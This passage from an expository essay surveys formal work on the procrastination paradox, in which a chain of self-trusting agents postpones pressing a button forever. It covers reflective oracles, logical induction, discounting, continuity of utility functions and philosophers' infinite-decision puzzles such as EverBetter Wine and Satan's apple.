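The false certainty persists because B(i) never observes a button. It relies on the oracle's answer about B(i+1), which depends on the oracle's answer about B(i+2), and so on, with no last program to tie the answers to an actual press. The outcome is less bad than with P, under which the agents always wait. Here, whether they always wait depends on which of many acceptable oracles they have, but the definition of a reflective oracle does not favour one that gets the button pressed.

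Everyone waiting is also not an equilibrium in the usual game-theoretic sense, because each agent could do better by changing only its own action. If nobody presses, each agent gets 0 but could have got 1 by pressing. The agents do not detect this because they judge waiting by what B(i+1) outputs.

### Oracles that a program can approximate

Later work on reflective oracles is about how agents can learn about others as capable as themselves. A Bayesian agent starts with a range of hypotheses about its surroundings and updates their probabilities as it observes more. It can learn how another agent behaves only if its hypotheses include the truth, which is difficult when the other agent is also a Bayesian learner with an equally wide range of hypotheses. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem.

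*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves the grain of truth problem with the class of all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. The best-performing agents for this class also belong to it, so each can treat the others as part of its environment. A Bayesian agent may still play badly in an unknown environment, but agents do better with Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it. For any small margin, these agents converge to behaviour in which none could gain more than that margin by changing its strategy.

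*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to any computable game, including games whose rules the players do not know. Its strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate them by a series of guesses that eventually settle, though there is no general way to tell when they have. The paper uses the same methods to construct an agent that predicts its own behaviour and has consistent beliefs about its policy.

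This partly answers Yudkowsky's original complaint that nobody knew how to compute anything of the kind. But consistent beliefs about oneself do not solve the button problem. In Taylor's version, an oracle can make every agent wait and still give a consistent account of every program, including the agents.

### A successor that might fail

A participant in an online discussion suggested that the paradox goes away if the agent cannot fully rely on its successor. In this proposal, agents choose partly at random, taking action a with probability proportional to p(a)·e^(α·E[U|a]). Here p(a) is a fixed starting weight, E[U|a] is the expected utility of the action, and α measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. Every successor then has some chance of not pressing the button, so at some point pressing it now should be better than leaving it to a successor.

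These agents do press the button, because each one sometimes presses at random. Suppose pressing and waiting have equal starting weights. Even an agent that considers waiting just as good as pressing will then press with probability one half. The chance that ten such agents in a row all wait is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that nobody ever presses is zero. A patient agent therefore loses nothing by leaving the task to its successors.

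A different kind of failure gives the agent a reason to press. If at each step there is a one-in-a-million chance that the line of agents ends before the successor can act, waiting is worth at most 0.999999, however confident the agent is about its successors, while pressing is worth 1. The risk works like a discount on late presses, so every agent presses immediately, and in the oracle version this is the only solution.

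The paradox returns if failures are only temporary. Suppose the button sometimes jams when an agent presses it, but later agents can try again. An agent that is certain a later press will succeed still has no reason to press it now. The conditions again force that certainty and allow every agent to wait. However, a small chance of losing the opportunity permanently is enough to prevent the paradox.

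### Logical induction

P is already certain of every theorem of its base theory. A real reasoner discovers theorems over time and needs probabilities for statements it has not yet proved or disproved. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, now the best-known theory of how to assign such probabilities.

Logical induction works like a market. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for shares in various sentences. A share in φ is worth 1 if φ turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The reasoner, called a logical inductor, sets its prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price of a share in φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ.

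*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, includes a theorem about self-knowledge. Roughly, if Pₙ(φ) is clearly between a and b on day n, then the reasoner is nearly certain of this on the same day, and its remaining doubt shrinks towards zero over time. The reasoner can also handle liar sentences, such as a sentence for each day n that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below one half. If the prices stayed well below one half, the sentences would be true and a trader could profit by buying them. If the prices stayed well above one half, the sentences would be false and a trader could profit by selling them. The prices therefore converge on one half.

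The paper compares this to asking someone how probable they find the claim "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". A thoughtful person would answer about 80 per cent, and so does the reasoner once it has learned how such sentences work.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a theorem about trust in one's later beliefs. The probability the reasoner gives φ today, on the assumption that it will give φ a probability above p on some specified later day, must be at least about p. If it were persistently much lower, a trader could buy φ today on that condition and sell it later at a profit. The theorem resembles the trust schema, with "my later self will be fairly confident of φ" in place of "my successor will prove φ". Löb's theorem does not rule it out, because the trust is approximate and becomes reliable only in the long run.

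Nobody seems to have published an analysis of the button goal for agents that use logical induction, but known theorems settle part of the question. Suppose that agent n presses on day n if Pₙ(B(n+1)) is below 0.99 and otherwise waits, and that nobody presses from day N on. If the base theory could prove this, the probability assigned to B(N) would fall towards zero. From day N on, B(n+1) implies B(N), so Pₙ(B(n+1)) would also fall towards zero. Once it was below 0.99, an agent would press, which contradicts the assumption. So these agents can procrastinate forever only if the base theory cannot prove that they do.

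The agent and its successors could still put off pressing the button forever. B(N) would then be a false Σ1 statement that nobody ever refutes, and the theorem about trust does not force the agent to lower the probability of B(N). The agent could learn to predict correctly, one day at a time, that its successors will wait, while thinking it very likely that one of them will eventually press the button.

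One could exclude such beliefs by requiring the probability of "some agent presses" to be the limit of the probabilities of "one of the first n agents presses" as n grows. Gaifman and Marc Snir studied probability functions that meet this requirement and give every truth of arithmetic probability 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains why no formula of arithmetic can define such a function for a language that includes arithmetic. If one could, the true sentences of arithmetic would be exactly those with probability 1, so the formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

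A logical inductor's prices converge, and a program computes each day's prices, so their limits are definable in arithmetic. These limits therefore break the requirement for some statements, though not necessarily for B(N). *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* discusses avoiding this by defining only the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, but calls that unsatisfying because the aim was to assign probabilities to more complex statements. An agent that has to reason about an endless line of successors needs probabilities for those more complex statements.

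### Self-trust without proofs

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this in *Understanding Trust*. Their agent maximises expected utility and follows updateless decision theory, so it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

Their main theorem is that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof compares changing a later decision now with leaving that decision to the later self. The agent knows that its later self will choose whatever maximises expected utility, so forcing a choice in advance cannot improve on that, even if the agent does not know what the later self will choose.

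The theorem depends on several strong assumptions. The environment must reward an agent for what it does, not for how its program works. The agent must not need to coordinate its separate decisions. Each modification can change only one later decision and cannot set off further modifications. Finally, the agent must expect its later self's choice to be worth at least as much as the best available option. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

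The last assumption sets a lower limit on the agent's expectations but no upper limit, so the agent may overestimate its later self. That is the error to avoid in the button problem, because an agent that wrongly expects its successor to press the button has no reason to press it or to modify itself. The theorem is about approving a successor, so an agent could satisfy its conclusion while waiting forever.

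Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires an agent to have beliefs about its own expectations. They suggest making this precise with Christiano's system, which no computer could run. Logical induction is closer to something a program can do, but it does not yet fit their decision theory. An inductor's early probabilities are almost arbitrary, which makes them a poor basis for an agent that judges its actions by its earliest beliefs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on the probabilities would fix this.

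They also expect more realistic theorems to retain some limits on self-modification, especially for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether an endless chain of modifications was a good idea, because it cannot observe the outcome at any finite time. Similarly, however long the agent has waited to press the button, its observations are still compatible with a later press.

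## Changing the goal: deadlines, discounting and the objection from infinity

The agent can keep waiting because the button goal has no deadline and gives a late press as much value as an early one. The repairs so far mostly change how the agents reason rather than the goal. Changing the goal also works, even for some theories that prove falsehoods about the original goal. It is harder to say whether a designer may change the goal in this way.

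### A last chance at step 3

Suppose the button works only at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3. A press at any of these steps is worth 1, and missing them all is worth 0. The agents use Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain of consistent but unsound theories. Each agent presses by default and waits only if it has a proof that waiting is at least as good.

It is easiest to work backwards from the end:

- At step 3, pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. T(3) can calculate both values, so it refutes the claim that waiting is at least as good. Since T(3) is consistent, it does not also prove that claim, and agent 3 presses.
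- At step 2, waiting is worth 1, because agent 3 will press. T(2) proves that waiting is harmless by the usual argument from trust, so agent 2 may wait.
- At steps 1 and 0, the same argument applies, so agents 1 and 0 may wait too.

If the suggesters propose waiting whenever they can, agent 3 presses the button because of the deadline, which provides the base case that the endless chain lacks. Agent 0 was therefore right to rely on its successors. The same trust schema misleads the agents when there is no deadline. It does no harm here because the agents use it only for claims about a four-step calculation, and a consistent theory that includes PA cannot be wrong about those.

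A deadline does not help an agent that uses the inconsistent theory T, because T also proves that 0 is at least as large as 1. If the suggester found such a proof at step 3, the agent would miss its last chance to do the task.

### A reward that shrinks

Now suppose the button works forever, but a press at step t is worth 0.9 to the power t. A press is worth 1 at step 0, 0.9 at step 1, 0.81 at step 2, and so on. An agent that waits at any step loses at least a tenth of what a press at that step would be worth.

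The six-line proof now has a weaker conclusion. Let each agent measure values from its own step, so that pressing at once is always worth 1. The first line changes from EU(0) = EU(s) to

EU(0) = 0.9 · EU(s).

The other lines of the proof are still valid, including the one that uses the trust schema, but they establish only that EU(0) ≥ 0.9 · EU(1). The verifier requires EU(0) ≥ EU(1), so the agent presses. It trusts its successor as much as before, but that trust no longer justifies waiting. If the theory is consistent, no other proof can justify waiting either, because waiting is worth at most 0.9 and pressing is worth 1.

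Discounting also determines the value of waiting forever, which the original equation did not. When every agent waits, the equation becomes EU(0) = 0.9 · EU(0), and its only solution is EU(0) = 0.

A far weaker discount would be enough. With a factor of 0.999999, each step of delay reduces the reward by a millionth, and the agent still presses at once. But the discount also affects the agent's other choices. At one step per second, even this factor halves the value of a result for about every eight days of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a cure worth 1 that takes 50 steps to find has a present value of about 0.005, so the agent would prefer something trivial worth 0.01 now.

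Discounting can also fail if pressing the button becomes more valuable over time. If the value grows by 20 per cent at each step, a discount factor of 0.9 still leaves a net gain of 8 per cent per step, so the agent always does better to wait another step.

### Continuity

With either a deadline or a discount, very late actions can change the utility only slightly or not at all. Mathematicians call this property continuity. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines it precisely for a version of AIXI that can pursue goals other than collecting rewards.

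Many endless histories can share the same first n steps, and there is a tightest upper and lower bound on their utilities. The utility function is continuous if, for every history, the two bounds for its first n steps both approach its utility as n grows.

Suppose nobody ever presses the button. With a deadline at step 3, the upper and lower bounds on utility are both 0 once that step has passed. With the discount, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound after n steps is 0.9 to the power n, which falls below 0.01 at step 44. With the original goal, the lower bound stays at 0 and the upper bound at 1, however many steps pass.

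Wyeth and Hutter require continuity because without it there may be no best policy. In their example, only the first press counts, and it earns 1 − 1/t at step t, so a press earns 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. The agent should press at some point, but waiting one more step always earns more. The button goal is also discontinuous, but it does have a best policy, which is to press at once.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, points out that any utility function a program can compute is continuous. To calculate a utility to within a given margin of error, the program has to stop after reading finitely many steps of the history, so the unread steps cannot change the result by more than about that margin. A program for the button goal would have to search the history for a press and would never stop if there was none.

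Fallenstein suggested requiring continuity for agents with reflective oracles, in the hope of proving that they would then act optimally.

### A weaker condition

The forum post *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* attributes the paradox to a "topological pathology" of the goal and proposes a weaker remedy, upper semicontinuity. It requires only that the upper bound approach the utility of the history. The utility may therefore jump up in the limit but not down.

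The post tests the button goal with a series of histories in which the agent presses exactly once, at step 0 in the first history, step 1 in the second, and so on. The later the press, the longer the history matches the one in which the agent never presses. Every history in the series scores 1, but never pressing scores 0. The score therefore drops in the limit, so the button goal violates both conditions.

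| Goal | Score approached as the event comes ever later | Score if it never comes | Continuous? | Upper semicontinuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A press at any step is worth 1 | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| A press by step 3 is worth 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| A press at step t is worth 0.9 to the power t | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| The first press, at step t, is worth 1 − 1/t | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| Avoiding a disaster forever is worth 1 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |

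The weaker condition is useful because it allows pure safety goals, as in the last row. Such a goal violates continuity because utility jumps up if the disaster never comes.

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* states without proof that upper semicontinuity resolves the paradox in the precise sense of Yudkowsky's note. A short argument supports the claim. Suppose that after any finite number of delays, some outcome worth at least v is still possible. As the number of delays grows, these outcomes agree with the history of endless waiting for longer and longer, so by upper semicontinuity endless waiting is itself worth at least v.

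The agents could still be wrong about how their successors will act. But "the actual outcome is worth at least v" now means that the upper bound is at least v no matter how many steps have passed. If the agents always finish deciding and a program can calculate the bounds, this is a Π1 statement, and a consistent theory that includes PA proves no false Π1 statements. So for such a goal, even the theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain cannot prove that the outcome is worth at least v when it is worth less.

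Some goals violate both conditions and still don't lead to procrastination. If a press at step t is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^t, late presses are worth about 0.5 and never pressing is worth 0. But each delay lowers the value of the press, so the agents press at once.

### Does an infinite problem matter?

Some readers doubt that the paradox needs a repair, because no machine will run for infinitely many steps and many sound methods fail on infinite decision problems. One participant in an online discussion found the paradox hard to take seriously for this reason and thought it unreasonable to demand correct answers in such cases. The example in which a press earns 1 − 1/t gives this objection some weight. Maximising expected utility, the standard account of rational choice, recommends no action there, but hardly anyone would reject it because of that.

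One reply is that people see at once that someone has to press the button, even in the infinite case. If the formal agents do not see this, the formalism leaves out something about human reasoning, and might leave it out in other situations too. An agent that uses ZFC does press the button, but it cannot trust its later selves as people can. MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but considers such proofs the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about one's successors.

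A finite world does not remove the problem by itself either, because the agents act on what their axioms describe. Suppose the button breaks after step 3, but the axioms describe a button that works forever and an endless line of successors. Agents that use Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain may then wait at steps 0 to 3, so that none of them presses the button in time. A similar programming mistake is a function that calls itself with no stopping condition. It runs until the computer's memory is full and never returns a result.

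The mistake in the axioms is easy to correct, though, by adding a small risk of permanent failure, which makes agents press the button at once. Any realistic description of a machine would include such a risk, so the objection from infinity is fairly strong against the simple button problem.

It is weaker against the claim that all of people's goals are continuous. In the discussion of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of rational agents, called discontinuous utility functions "strange and poorly motivated". Demski replied that a theory of rational preferences should cover as many coherent preferences as possible, to avoid ruling out some that people really have.

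The survival of a civilisation may be an example. Someone who thinks that no finite lifespan for a wonderful civilisation would be almost as good as lasting forever has a discontinuous utility function, but it can still be upper semicontinuous. Suppose that surviving for T years is worth 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a fixed number of years, and surviving forever is worth 2. The value approaches 1 as T grows, then jumps up to 2 at infinity. So this example is an argument against requiring continuity, but not against requiring upper semicontinuity. Wanting a conjecture proved some day, no matter when, violates both conditions.

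*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* also argues that discounting makes an agent neglect the distant future less than it seems to. The agents in the post consider every history that a program could produce and give more weight to those with shorter programs. A late period of one history can be the beginning of another, so even an agent with a steep discount cares a good deal about late periods. A commenter objected that such an agent would care more about remote times with short descriptions than about other equally remote times, and saw no strong reason for this preference.

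Demski's proposal keeps the button goal but drops the requirement that an agent be able to compute the utility of a whole history. The agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it revises as time passes. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* notes that such an agent presses at once if it has any doubt that it will press later. The post does not present this as a solution to the paradox, because it leaves aside the logical difficulties. An agent that uses logical induction could still procrastinate forever if waiting also brings some benefit.

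Kosoy doubted that the required probabilities would usually be computable. Suppose someone picks a program at random at the start, and the button gets pressed at step n exactly if the program halts after n steps. A computer can simulate this process for any finite number of steps. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it.

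There is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever, so Demski would let people judge. If someone watching the system would tell it to press the button now, the system is not doing what people want, and the way it learns their values should take that reaction into account.

### Wine that always improves

Philosophers were discussing endless postponement long before 2013. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that John Pollock published in 1983 about when to drink a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which improves forever. Drinking it on any day is worse than waiting until the next, but never drinking it wastes the wine. The reward of 1 − 1/t has the same structure.

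In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne collect several puzzles of this kind. They call a ban on infinite cases a "craven line of retreat" and would accept one only as a last resort. In one puzzle, a man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. Each evening he gets the same offer and accepts it, so he spends eternity in Hell. In another, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off eating any given piece than not eating it, so she eats them all.

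According to Arntzenius and colleagues, the man in Purgatory reasons badly because he ignores which offers he will accept later. Eve may make no mistake. If her present choice cannot influence her later ones, each piece is worth taking, and she loses the Garden because she cannot bind herself to stop. They conclude that such a loss does not count against the theory of rational choice. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected.

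Unlike Eve, a self-modifying agent could rewrite itself into a program that drinks the wine on day 1,000 and never reconsiders. If drinking on day t earns a reward of 1 − 1/t, this program earns 0.999. A later day would earn slightly more, but any late day earns close to 1.

The button agent does not need to bind later agents, because a single press at step 0 achieves the whole goal whatever they do. Waiting gains nothing. The closest case in Arntzenius and colleagues is Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so Fred is indifferent each time, says "0" every time and wins nothing. They think Fred was irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1", and otherwise made no irrational choice. Waiting seems just as harmless to the button agent as saying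 "0" does to Fred, but unlike the button agent, Fred could never have succeeded with a single action.

The button agent also avoids the mistake made by the man in Purgatory, because it considers what its successors will do. However, it predicts their actions incorrectly.

Correct beliefs about the future would not solve the wine puzzle. Suppose a different person has the bottle each day, everyone wants somebody to drink the wine as late as possible, and everyone knows what the later people would do. Each person would then drink the wine if and only if no later person would. They cannot all follow this rule, for the same reason that Yablo's sentences are paradoxical. The button agents avoid this problem, because an agent would press the button at once if it knew that all its successors would wait.
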